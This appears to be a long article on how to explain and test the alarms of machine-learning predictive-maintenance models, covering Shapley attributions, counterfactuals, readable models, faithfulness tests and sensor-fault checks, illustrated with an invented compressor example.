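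The usual alternative is to fill in the missing reading with values that are likely given the remaining readings. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it can attribute risk to a sensor the model doesn't use. Suppose a pipe has two thermometers that always agree, and the model uses only the first. The predicted risk is 0.50 with the observed readings and 0.02 with normal ones. If the calculation replaces each reading independently, it attributes the full 0.48 increase to the first thermometer. If it infers the missing reading from the other thermometer, it attributes 0.24 to each.

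A developer looking for errors in a model needs the independent method, because it shows what the model used. The inferring method instead shows which sensors carry the information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two methods' results can differ by any factor, so a Shapley value means little unless the vendor states which method produced it.

Correlation between sensors can also make an explanation blame a healthy one. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) simulated two correlated sensors and corrupted only the second. Their detector scores how unlikely a set of readings is in normal operation. As the error at the second sensor grew, the probability that the Shapley value also flagged the first approached 1. The two readings are very unlikely together because the sensors no longer agree, and the Shapley formula divides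 the resulting score between them. With a correlation of 0.9 and a large error, the healthy sensor receives about 40% of the total score, even if it reads exactly its average. Scoring each sensor separately kept such false blame reasonably rare.

The problem does not always arise. In a follow-up, *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) used the best possible detector for a known type of anomaly and proved that the two approaches are identical when sensors are independent. When sensors were strongly correlated, Shapley values did better if the correlation was positive and worse if it was negative. Both papers study two sensors with simple statistical distributions, so they can't show how often the problem occurs on a compressor with dozens of channels. They do give a technician reason to check a blamed sensor's close neighbours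 too.

### Grouping thousands of readings

Models that read data over a period of time have far more inputs than there are sensors. The system that Poland and colleagues built takes 720 hourly summaries of 324 numbers each, or 233,280 inputs. Nobody could use a list of that many shares of the prediction, and most of them would be tiny. The order of the inputs also matters, because replacing one second of a smooth temperature curve with an average value creates a jump that no compressor could produce.

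Many developers calculate a share for every input and then add up the shares that belong to each sensor. Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, form the groups first. Their method treats each group as a single player, so it replaces all the readings in the group together. It offers three groupings:

- by moment, which shows when the trouble began or ended;
- by sensor or actuator (a device such as a valve or pump), which shows where to look;
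- by process, which shows the part of the plant affected.

The method was tested on SWaT, a small but fully working water-treatment plant built for security research. The plant recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second for 11 days, and researchers attacked it 36 times in the last four. A neural network read the data in ten-second windows, with 69 numbers per second, and detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. The method replaced missing readings with values from 500 recorded windows and averaged the model's outputs. About 12% of those windows came from attacks, so the baseline reflected the plant's average condition, including attacks.

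For each detected attack, Franco de la Peña and colleagues checked whether the group with the largest share was the one under attack:

| Grouping | ShaTS correct | SHAP, with shares added up afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or actuator | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Process | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

In one attack on a chemical sensor, ShaTS assigned that sensor 92% of the total attribution, while SHAP assigned it 17.8% and another sensor 17.9%. In an attack on a valve, ShaTS identified the correct process but the wrong valve. Knowing the process may be enough for an operator to decide where to send a crew.

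SHAP's poor result may come partly from sampling. With 44 devices there are about 18 trillion possible groups, so both methods try only a sample. ShaTS used up to 880 combinations to estimate each device's share. SHAP used 3,428 in all to estimate the shares of 690 inputs, so its estimates probably contain more random error. More combinations might have improved SHAP's result, but they would have taken longer to compute, and the plant produces new readings every second.

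The attacks also differ from wear because an attacker typically interferes with one or a few devices, while a worn bearing may slowly change the readings of many. Even on SWaT, ShaTS sometimes gave the largest share to a device that showed an attack's effect. When researchers attacked the inlet valve of the raw-water tank, it gave the largest share to the tank's level sensor. The network had probably seen other parts of many of the same attacks in training, because the researchers split every 1,000 seconds of the record into training and test data, so results on new attacks could be worse.

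Grouping by moment gave the clearest pictures. The latest seconds in each window had the largest shares as an attack began, and the largest shares shifted to the earliest seconds as it ended. For a slow compressor fault, a similar display could help a technician match its start to a repair or a change of load. But the evidence is thin, because only nine of the 21 attacks had a beginning or end in the test data.

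### Following the gradient

Shapley methods need only the model's outputs, so an owner can use them on a secret model if the vendor allows enough queries. Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. The simplest one calculates how much the output would change if each reading changed very slightly. It fails when the predicted risk has levelled off. If a bearing is so hot that the model already gives a 99% risk, one more degree hardly changes the output, so the method attributes almost none of the alarm to temperature even though temperature caused it.

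Integrated gradients avoid this by moving from the baseline to the observed readings in small steps and adding up the effect of each step. The result depends on the baseline, as a Shapley value does. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) used this method on a model that predicts bearing life. The heat maps mostly highlighted peaks and fluctuations in the vibration signal. The paper presents this as a sign that the model relies on physically meaningful features, but a plausible heat map is weak evidence until someone tests whether those features drive the output.

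### The smallest change that would cancel the alarm

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the readings that would have changed the model's output. The two invented tables contain rough examples. Against the all-load baseline, returning either reading to normal would bring the risk below the 22.2% threshold, to 6% or 10%. Against the full-load baseline, returning vibration to normal would leave the risk at 40%, while returning temperature to normal would cut it to 8%. This format may suit an operator better than shares of 0.07 and 0.39 because it relates directly to the decision to stop.

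With thousands of readings, a computer has to search for the change. It usually starts from the observed window and minimises

penalty while the alarm remains + λ × distance from the observed readings

The search adjusts the readings step by step until the model no longer raises an alarm, and the number λ sets how heavily it penalizes large changes. Without further constraints, the search tends to change every sensor's reading a little, which doesn't help anyone find a fault.

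*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Srinivasan, Singapura Ravi and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by first picking the sensors whose readings the autoencoder reconstructs badly for more than 90% of the window, then letting only those change. The result changes few sensors, but because the method drops the distance term, it isn't necessarily the smallest possible change.

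On data from a truck with 11 sensor signals, 1,338 of 1,350 explanations were valid, meaning that the same autoencoder would have classified the changed window as normal. The explanations altered 17% of the signals on average, compared with 99% when the search could change anything. In one case, a signal had gone flat while another that normally moves with it kept moving. The explanation restored movement to the flat signal, which made it easy to see that the sensor had broken. All 1,350 windows came from two faulty runs, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent windows would be.

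The method did less well on SKAB, a test rig with a water pump, where 68% of the explanations were valid. The share was almost the same for correct alarms (1,885 of 2,788) and false ones (1,068 of 1,573), so an operator cannot tell from a valid counterfactual whether the alarm is correct. The counterfactual shows only what the model would have classified as normal.

#### Changes that a machine could make

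A search may also find readings that no machine could produce, such as a temperature that falls by 30 degrees in one second. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods for data with several channels often give invalid or implausible results. In its experiments with radar gestures and handwriting, people found explanations easier to interpret when the altered data looked realistic. The paper concludes that changing as few inputs as possible is not enough.

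Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptCF*, change named properties, such as the size of a movement or the strength of a frequency band. This could suit vibration data, since engineers already link certain frequencies to certain faults. *Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026) instead searches for possible futures of a process that fit its past behaviour and lead to the desired outcome. It uses records from a food plant where vacuum losses disrupt odour removal.

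To be useful as advice, an explanation must also be limited to changes an operator can make. Operators can often reduce load or speed, but they can't change the weather or undo wear. *SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for survival models that searches for input changes that would raise the predicted remaining life by a chosen percentage. It divides the inputs into those the search may edit and those it must leave alone. The search penalises falling short of the target, large changes, sudden jumps from one reading to the next, and readings far from the training data. Every edited value must also stay within the usual range in the training data. Finally, the method restores the edited inputs one at a time, keeping each restoration if the prediction still meets the target.

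The table gives the share of cases in which the method reached its target on two sets of simulated aircraft engines and on the Scania trucks.

| Target for predicted remaining life | C-MAPSS engines | N-CMAPSS engines | Scania trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 73% | 92% | 38% |
| 20% longer | 53% | 77% | 18% |
| 50% longer | 60% | 0% | 15% |

The published rates are consistent with tests on only 15 engines, 13 engines and 66 trucks, so differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful. *SurvCF(t)* states in its conclusion that plausibility was above 0.77 throughout, but in its results for the C-MAPSS engines, only 20% to 53% of the edited histories passed the plausibility check. The check is also lenient, because it uses only each input's average over the window, so a history with an impossible sequence of values could pass.

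Karazian and colleagues illustrate the method with a truck whose predicted remaining life rises from 77 to 97 time units after changes to three of its eight activity counters. That truck is far from typical. Across all the trucks, the method missed the 20% target more than four times out of five and changed over 90% of the counters on average, which is too many to be of much use to a driver.

The counters also record past use, so to turn such an explanation into advice, the owner has to assume that the same change in future use would make the truck last longer. The survival model has learned only that certain patterns of use tend to go with longer lives. Trucks that run long motorway journeys may last longer because of those journeys, or because their owners service them better. A compressor is an even clearer example, because moving its vibration sensor to a quieter part of the casing might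 lower the predicted risk but wouldn't repair the bearing.

### Models that an engineer can read

Attributions and counterfactuals are computed after a prediction and are separate from the calculation that produced it. A directly readable model needs neither, because its calculation is simple enough to follow. For example, the vibration zones in ISO 20816-3 are rules applied to one input. A decision tree is a longer set of such rules, in which each result determines which rule applies next.

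Readable models differ from surrogate trees, which *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) lists among the ways to explain a black box. Developers train a surrogate tree to imitate the black box, which still produces the alarm. The operator can read the tree, but it may give a different result from the black box in the case at hand.

#### Trees on the Porto metro

In *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams*, García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to monitor the compressed-air units on Porto metro trains. Sixteen sensors recorded pressure, temperature, airflow, motor current and switch positions once a second. The software turned these readings into 336 inputs describing the average, spread and frequencies of each signal over four lengths of time.

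The method explains a prediction by following the case's path through the tree, counting how often each input appears, and filling in a text template. One example lists a significant change in a pressure sensor's readings lasting more than 30 minutes and unusual airflow lasting more than two minutes, and gives the diagnosis as a leak in the air dryer. A maintenance crew could act on that, but the input ranked most important in the same explanation would mean little to most crews. It is the frequency content of the reservoir pressure over a window whose length came from a statistical rule.

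The path summary also omits some inputs, because it records an input only where the reading was above the tree's limit. If a drop in pressure sent the case down the other branch, the summary wouldn't show it, even though an engineer checking for a leak would look for that drop.

A single adaptive tree, which replaces its branches as data change, classified 95.9% of cases correctly, and a forest of 50 such trees classified 99.6% correctly. The tree scored 90.9 and the forest 98.9 on the macro F-score, which combines precision and recall and gives rare types of failure the same weight as common ones. García-Méndez and colleagues recommend the forest and describe it as explainable because engineers can inspect its trees, but few people could follow 50 trees voting on 336 inputs. If only the single tree is readable, choosing a readable model means accepting about ten times as many errors.

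The scores in that comparison mostly measure how well the models recognise a failure in progress. The data contain only three failures, and the researchers also labelled the two hours before each one as failure. Those hours make up at most 9% of the cases labelled as failure, and the rest come from periods when the air or oil was already leaking. The models also learned the correct label of each case before they classified the next one. A rule that repeated the previous label would have been wrong about six times in some 12,000 cases, a better result than the forest's. Nobody could supply those labels in service, because nobody would know that a failure was two hours away.

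#### Expected and measured values

Another readable design predicts what a sensor should show and compares that with what it does show. Suppose, with invented figures, that a healthy compressor's outlet temperature in degrees Celsius follows

50 + 0.4 × load in per cent + 0.6 × outdoor temperature

At 80% load on a 25-degree day, the formula gives an expected compressor temperature of 97 degrees. If the sensor shows 108, the compressor is 11 degrees hotter than expected, and the operator knows that neither the load nor the weather explains the difference. The operator can also check the formula against the reading from another day with the same load and weather.

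The model that supplies the expected value may itself be a neural network. One family of detectors forecasts the next readings and raises an alarm when the measured ones are too far off (Srinivasan et al.). The operator still sees the measured and expected temperatures and can judge whether the expected one is reasonable. Autoencoders allow a similar display because they reconstruct every sensor's reading. But they reconstruct all the readings from the same compressed summary, so one broken sensor can shift the expected values of healthy ones.

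This design explains what is unusual but leaves the operator to estimate the risk. The operator can't convert "eleven degrees too hot" into a probability of failure, and compare it with the 22.2% threshold, until someone has recorded how often such a difference led to a breakdown.

### Whether to replace the black box

Rudin, who found that simple models lost no accuracy on New York's electrical grid, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. This argument is strong for shutdown decisions. The explanation of a readable model is the calculation itself, so it can't misdescribe the model. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be a readable model that could replace it. Separate explanation software can also contain errors. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that reading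 the wrong field of a common explanation tool reversed every explanation it gave. The mistake was caught, but an operator looking at a screen would have had little chance of noticing it.

The main objection is that readable models may be less accurate. Evidence on the size of the loss is mixed, and little of it comes from industrial machines:

- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* measured an AUROC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per input.
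- *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines, a more elaborate model of the same additive kind, as about as accurate as random forests and other leading black boxes.
- Mastriani, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Segmentation for Interpretable Predictive Maintenance in Complex Systems*, had experts sort a database server's measurements by meaning, such as delay or throughput. Models that used the expert selection predicted faults better than models that used the leftover measurements, and the researchers call the results competitive overall.

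Additive models lose accuracy mainly where readings matter in combination. They usually add up effects on the logarithm of the odds. For the invented compressor, suppose such a model gave the right risk with both readings normal (2%), with only vibration high (10%) and with only temperature high (6%). It would then give 26% with both high, just above the stopping threshold, although the true risk is 50%. Developers can add a term for the pair, and the model stays readable if it needs only a few such terms.

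*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* argues that its small gap supports using the black box. The explanations preserved most of the black box's predictive content, so a user could keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would have shown. The paper acknowledges that an explanation spread over forty inputs could score well on its measure and still be useless to a practitioner.

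*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which deals with satellite images of storms, weighs the same trade-off differently. It accepts that readable models may be less accurate on average, but argues that they reduce the risk of catastrophic errors because developers can see what the model will do in unfamiliar cases. Readable models also take more work at the start, since experts must design suitable inputs for each application. That work may be hard to do well for raw vibration read thousands of times a second, so the case for a deep network is strongest there. Even a readable type of model can become too complex to follow. The best settings for the Porto tree allowed up to 50 levels, so a single prediction could depend on the answers to 50 questions.

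At the stricter invented alarm setting for the ten compressors, with 70% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate, each percentage point of recall is worth about €18,000 a year to the owner. A readable model with 65% recall and the same false-positive rate would therefore cost about €91,000 a year more. A needless stop costs €200,000, and this setting produces about 2.6 false alarms a year. The readable model would recover its extra cost if it helped operators recognise about one in six false alarms before stopping the machine, without leading them to dismiss correct ones. The accuracy figures don't measure whether operators can do this.

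The owner also has too few failures on site to measure a five-point difference. Telling 65% recall from 70% would take well over a thousand failures for each model if they were tested separately. A vendor with a large fleet could train a readable model on the same records as the black box and test both on the same failures, which would take fewer failures. An owner who is asked to accept a black box because it is more accurate can reasonably ask for that comparison, reported as missed failures and false alarms.

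## Testing whether an explanation can be relied on

Suppose the explanation beside an alarm on one of the invented compressors attributes most of the predicted risk to vibration. An operator could ask three things about it:

- Is it faithful, meaning that the vibration readings really drove the model's output?
- Does it point to the real fault, so that a technician who checks the bearings will find something wrong?
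- Does it help to tell a true alarm from a false one?

A faithful explanation can fail on the other two counts. If a loose cable makes the vibration sensor read too high, the model may give a 60% risk of failure because of those readings, and the explanation will correctly name vibration. The explanation will look convincing because failing bearings do vibrate, but the bearing is sound and the alarm is false. Even if an explanation leads a technician to a worn bearing, that may not settle whether the alarm was true, because the bearing might have run for months.

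An unfaithful explanation can also be right about the fault by luck. For example, software that lists the sensors furthest from their normal values may include the right one, regardless of which sensors the model used to make its prediction.

Developers have several ways to test explanations, and most of them need no access to the model's internals:

| Test | Sign of failure | What the owner needs |
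|---|---|---|
| Delete the inputs ranked highest | The predicted risk falls no faster than after random deletions | A way to submit altered readings |
| Plant a fault of known origin | The explanation names unrelated sensors | A way to submit altered readings, or past faults with a confirmed cause |
| Repeat the explanation, or change the readings slightly | The top sensor changes although the predicted risk doesn't | A way to submit the same or altered readings |
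| Compare several methods | They name different sensors | A way to submit altered readings, and a second explanation tool |
| Randomise the model's weights | The explanation stays the same | The model's internals, or the vendor's help |

A vendor's live system may read the plant's sensors directly and accept no other input. The owner then needs a test copy that accepts edited readings and returns both a prediction and an explanation. The best time to ask for this copy is before signing the contract.

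### Deleting the inputs that supposedly matter

If an explanation is faithful, replacing the readings it ranks highest with normal values should change the output more than replacing other readings. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) applies this test to a method that groups sensors whose readings depend on one another, splits each group's record wherever its behaviour shifts, and gives each resulting block one Shapley value. Kim and Park deleted the highest-ranked readings step by step and measured how much the model's error grew.

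Their method had the best score on all four data sets. On records from an electrical transformer it scored 26.5, compared with 24.4 for the next-best method and 10.3 for Kernel SHAP, a widely used version of SHAP. The other data came from phone motion sensors, heart recordings and share prices. None of the models predicted machine failures. The one for the electrical transformer forecast the load one hour ahead.

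An owner testing explanations of alarms should track the predicted risk instead of the error. Deleting the readings that caused a false alarm brings the prediction closer to the truth, so a test that gives higher scores when the error grows would give a low score to an explanation that correctly identified those readings.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted readings. Kim and Park used each sensor's average, which, as in the Shapley calculation, can produce combinations of readings no compressor has ever shown. The predicted risk may then change only because the combination is unrealistic, and an explanation that ranked the replaced sensor highly would score better as a result. When Kim and Park tried zeros and random noise on the transformer data, their method's score fell by only 4.0% and 4.8%. That is reassuring, but all three replacements ignore the other sensors' readings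 and can therefore produce impossible combinations.

A deletion test can also repeat the assumption it is supposed to check, such as which sensor values count as normal. In the invented two-sensor example, the explanation based on normal values from all loads ranked vibration slightly above temperature. A deletion test using the same normal values gives the same ranking. With normal values from full load, however, resetting temperature cuts the risk far more than resetting vibration, so the explanation fails the test.

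### Replacing readings with realistic ones

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, choose replacements that fit the rest of the machine's readings. Their method explains an anomaly score in four steps:

1. Set aside one sensor in the abnormal window.
2. Search the healthy records for the three windows in which the other sensors looked most similar. The search compares compressed versions of the windows, because distances between dozens of raw channels are unreliable.
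3. Put the set-aside sensor's readings from each of those windows into the abnormal one and recalculate the score.
4. Take the average fall in the score as that sensor's attribution, then repeat for every other sensor.

They also prove a limit on how far ordinary replacement can distort the result:

|conditional attribution − ordinary attribution| ≤ L × W

L is the fastest rate at which the score can change with that sensor's readings. W is the distance between the distribution of the sensor's normal readings across all conditions and their distribution under the conditions that the other sensors show at the time. If the sensor is independent of the others, W is zero and the two methods agree. For the motor current of a compressor at full load, W could be large.

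### Planting a fault of known origin

Deletion measures only an explanation's faithfulness to the model. Checking whether the explanation identifies the real fault requires cases with a known cause. Mishra and colleagues used 36 attacks on SWaT, the small water-treatment plant on which ShaTS was also tested, and counted how many of the attacked devices were among the three that the explanation ranked highest.

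| Method | Share of attacked devices in the top three, averaged over attacks |
|---|---|
| Conditional attribution, better version | 54% |
| ShaTS | 39% |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.5% |
| Three devices picked at random from 51 (calculated for comparison) | 5.9% |

Kernel SHAP did no better than chance. Even with conditional attribution, a technician who checked only the three top-ranked devices would have missed every attacked device in 14 of the 36 attacks.

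These results depend heavily on the set-up. ShaTS had ranked the attacked device first in 14 of 21 attacks in its developers' own test, which used a different detector and counted only detected attacks. Conditional attribution did worse with longer windows, finding 59% of the attacked devices with windows of five readings but 29% with windows of 500. That is discouraging for failure models that read weeks of data.

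A more accurate detector doesn't necessarily have better explanations. Mishra and colleagues applied the same explanation method to two similar detectors. The explanations for the one that was slightly better at detecting attacks ranked 43% of the attacked devices in the top three, compared with 54% for the other.

They also worked with data from an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They added spikes, offsets, noise, slow drift, dropouts and clipped signals to chosen sensors and report that the method consistently found them. Process engineers confirmed its results for nearly all the real anomalies they reviewed. This test is the closest of these to ordinary industrial use, but they published no counts for either result, so its weight is hard to judge.

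An owner can check whether the explanation finds a bad sensor by planting faults in the same way, for example by adding a slow drift to a healthy compressor's recorded outlet temperature. A worn bearing is harder to imitate because it may change vibration, temperature and motor current together. It may also be harder for conditional attribution to explain, because the method would be using abnormal readings to search for similar healthy windows.

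Past failures with a confirmed cause provide a more realistic test. Suppose, with invented figures, that each compressor has 12 sensors, that one of them is the right place to start for each failure, and that this sensor is among the explanation's top three in seven of ten past failures. Picking three sensors at random would do that well in only about one of every 300 such tests, so the explanation carries some information. But its true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and the ten compressors would take about four years to produce ten failures.

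Whoever designs the test can make it too easy. Kim and Park generated artificial records in which they knew which readings determined the outcome, then compared those readings with the ones each method marked. They scored each method by dividing the area where the two sets overlapped by the total area covered by either. Their method averaged 0.40 and the best rival 0.32. If the marked and true areas are the same size, a score of 0.40 means that 57% of the marked readings were correct. They warn that the test may favour their method, because they built the patterns in the records from the same kind of blocks that it uses. An owner should therefore choose the planted faults without telling the vendor what they are.

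### Repeating the explanation

Kernel SHAP tries only a sample of the possible combinations of inputs, so two runs on the same readings can give different explanations. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, also blame the usual practice of choosing comparison records at random. They instead used the 100 training records most similar to each anomaly, and tested this with five explanation methods on electricity data from a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office.

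The change reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average, with individual reductions from 4% to 80%. The reduction was statistically significant in 15 of 25 comparisons. But the study measured how much each input's attribution varied across different anomalies, not across repeated explanations of the same anomaly. A fridge left open and a faulty heater should have different explanations, yet software that gave every anomaly the same explanation would get a perfect score on this measure. The study also didn't check whether the explanations were correct.

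Kim and Park came closer to a true repeat by explaining one case from each of four data sets ten times, with different comparison records each time. Their method's explanations stayed similar, while Kernel SHAP's varied the most. However, four cases are too few to show how often an explanation would change in service.

An owner can request the same explanation ten times, then repeat the test after changing each reading by less than the sensor's margin of error. If vibration ranks first six times and temperature four times, chance determines what the technician works on first. Using more samples usually reduces the differences between identical runs but takes longer. If a tiny change in the readings moves the predicted risk from 20% to 50%, the problem is in the model, and the explanation should change with the prediction.

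*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof requires only that equally good models exist that rank two inputs in opposite orders. Suppose one such model relies mainly on a compressor's pressure and the other on its motor current. A ranking faithful to each model will change when the vendor replaces one with the other. A ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models, and one that ties the two inputs is incomplete. For a technician, the tie is probably the most useful of the three, because it shows that the model can't separate the two sensors.

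Stability is also easy to achieve without being right. A screen that always named vibration would pass every repeat test.

### Comparing methods and scrambling the model

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies showing that different explanation methods often give widely different results for the same prediction. When two methods disagree, the operator has reason not to rely on either result, but can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. Both may even be right, since a Shapley value and a counterfactual describe different things about the prediction.

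Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because methods that use the same unsuitable normal values can make the same mistake. Some overlap also happens by chance. Two random lists of three sensors out of 12 share at least one sensor 62% of the time. An owner should therefore compare the overlap with this chance rate before treating it as confirmation.

Randomising a network's weights, the numbers set during training, destroys what it learned about failures. If the heat map for a given window barely changes afterwards, it was showing the shape of the signal and not how the model reached its prediction. This would be a useful check on the bearing-life heat maps that highlighted peaks in the vibration signal, because a method that always highlights peaks would produce similar maps for a randomised network. The test is easier for Shapley methods to pass, because they work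 from the model's outputs and their results will almost always change when the outputs do.

Only someone with access to the weights can run this test, so the owner has to ask the vendor for it. If the explanation software can run separately, the owner can instead apply it to a simple formula, such as one in which risk depends only on vibration. If the temperature and vibration readings are independent, any sizeable attribution to temperature would reveal an error in the software. So would a negative attribution for a high vibration reading that raised the risk.

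### What attribution cannot guarantee

Passing these tests on some cases doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the total. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the share its own effect would receive alone.

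The theorem concerns what would happen to the output if one reading changed and the others stayed the same. Suppose a user tries to tell two possible behaviours apart from the attribution alone, for instance whether the risk would rise or fall. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, any rule the user adopts satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The two terms here are the probabilities of correctly recognising each behaviour, for the least favourable model. A coin flip gives 50% for both, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

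Two invented models that read only vibration show why:

| Vibration (invented) | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s, the normal value | 2% | 2% |
| 5 mm/s | 30% | 70% |
| 6 mm/s, the observed value | 50% | 50% |
| 7 mm/s | 70% | 30% |

Both models attribute 48 percentage points to vibration, the difference between 50% and 2%. Yet a drop to 5 mm/s would lower the predicted risk in model A and raise it in model B. A developer could easily end up with a model like B. If crews usually stopped the compressors that vibrated most, the training records would contain few failures at the highest readings.

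Attributions might be more reliable on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, none of which came from industrial machines. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data sets but also failed often.

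The theorem undermines a common reading of attributions, that a large positive value for vibration means the risk would fall if vibration fell. It doesn't cover linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. Nor does it show that attributions are useless for finding faults, because a technician looking for a broken part isn't asking what the model would predict at a vibration of 5 mm/s. ShaTS uses Shapley values and still found attacked devices far more often than chance.

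To answer that question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. An owner with a test copy can submit 5 and 7 mm/s and read the outputs. The researchers give the example of detecting a 1% change in output when the inputs change by up to 5%. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check ten inputs together with over 90% sensitivity, if the output can't change faster than the inputs. By the same formula, a single input needs about five queries.

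Later work has mostly extended these limits. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it leaves a simpler set of possible models than the prediction alone does. By this definition, Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions unless the user knows something about the function, such as how steeply it can change. An explanation can also become informative if the vendor attests that it holds for all readings close to the observed ones. Repeating the test with slightly changed readings checks only a few of those readings and can't replace the vendor's assurance.

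Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless without such assurances. That conclusion may be too strong for maintenance work, because their definition concerns what an explanation reveals about the model as a whole, and a crew can benefit from a list of sensors that is merely right more often than chance.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attribution can fail even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, but it also proves a positive result for attributions to whole groups. In the invented two-sensor example, a group attribution would assign the whole rise in risk to vibration and temperature together. The technician would then have both to investigate, without a misleading ranking of the two.

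*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes, more modestly, that each explanation should state all its assumptions, not only the baseline. An owner could then repeat the calculation under other assumptions, though that wouldn't show which ones suit the machine.

### Telling true alarms from false ones

The third question matters most to an operator deciding whether to stop a compressor, but it has the least evidence. Kim and Park, Mishra and colleagues, and Noorchenarboo and Grolinger don't compare explanations of true alarms with explanations of false ones. The nearest result comes from Srinivasan and colleagues' water-pump rig, where counterfactuals were valid about equally often for true and false alarms. That result covers only one property of one type of explanation, so other explanations might still help distinguish true alarms from false ones.

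One reason to expect little help from an attribution is that the readings, the model and the chosen baseline determine it, so it contains no new measurement. It can help only if the model made poor use of the readings, or if the operator can combine it with outside knowledge, such as the fact that a technician replaced a seal that morning.

Even a modest difference would be useful, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that temperature has the largest attribution in 60% of the compressor model's true alarms and 30% of its false ones. Of the 45 true and 199 false alarms in 10,000 machine-weeks, 27 true and about 60 false ones would show this pattern. Precision would be 31% for alarms with the pattern and 11% for the rest, compared with 18.4% for all alarms. The operator could then stop the compressor for alarms with the pattern, whose precision is above the 22.2% threshold, and keep it running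 for the rest.

An owner could look for such a pattern in ten years of archived data, which would contain about 23 true and 104 false alarms. With the invented rates, about 14 of the true alarms and 31 of the false ones would show the pattern, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. This test is valid only if the owner chooses the pattern before looking at the outcomes, because anyone who tries dozens of sensors and combinations on 127 alarms will probably find, by luck, one that seems to separate true alarms from false ones.

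## Checking the alarm before acting on it

In the invented compressor example, only 18.4% of the model's alarms are right, because failures are rare. Stopping is worthwhile only if the chance that the alarm is right is above 22.2%. Because the two figures are close, one good check can show the operator whether to stop. The checks below are listed in order, starting with those that take minutes at a screen. This order applies only while every measured value is below its TRIP limit.

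| Check | Raises belief in the alarm | Lowers belief in the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A second instrument shows the same change | The signal is frozen, or a second instrument disagrees |
| Operating regime | The training data contain many hours at this load and speed | The machine is running in a way the training data don't cover |
| Repairs and alterations | The readings have kept getting worse since the work | The readings moved to a new level at the time of the work and stayed there |
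| Failure mode | Several readings are changing as they did before a past failure | One reading has changed, but others that should follow it haven't |
| Independent evidence | A test with its own sensor finds damage | A test that usually finds this fault finds nothing |
| Time left | The predicted remaining life shrinks steadily as the days pass | The prediction jumps from ten days to 40 and back |

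### Whether the sensor is sound

Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed analysts from two process industries in northern Sweden and from a supplier of monitoring systems. They used the interviews to draw up a list of aims, the first of which is to reduce false alarms, particularly those caused by faulty cables and sensors. A failure model may not guard against these alarms. For example, the 72-machine system that Poland and colleagues built has no separate test for sensor faults, and it assumes that every channel stays correctly calibrated and belongs to the right machine.

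A reading can change because the machine changed, because the instrument is failing, or because something corrupted the value on its way to the software. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, lists signs that an operator can look for in a plot of the raw signal:

- A sensor may be stuck if it repeats exactly the same value. Klymenko's software uses six identical readings in a row, but switches this test off for coarse instruments that often repeat values when healthy.
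- Noise that grows while the average stays put suggests a failing instrument.
- Zeros, gaps and stretches that exactly repeat earlier readings suggest a fault in the data link.
- A jump faster than the machine could physically produce can't be a real change.

The last sign works well for temperature. A heavy casing can't warm by 15 degrees in a second, so a jump of that size must come from the instrument or the data link. The sign works badly for vibration, because real vibration can jump when a part breaks.

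Slow drift is much harder to recognise. The reading is the sum of the true value, the instrument's bias and some noise. If it rises slowly by five degrees, either the compressor is five degrees hotter or the thermometer reads five degrees too high, and the thermometer's record looks the same either way. Klymenko proves that no analysis of that record alone can distinguish the two cases, as long as the change is slow enough for the machine to have produced it.

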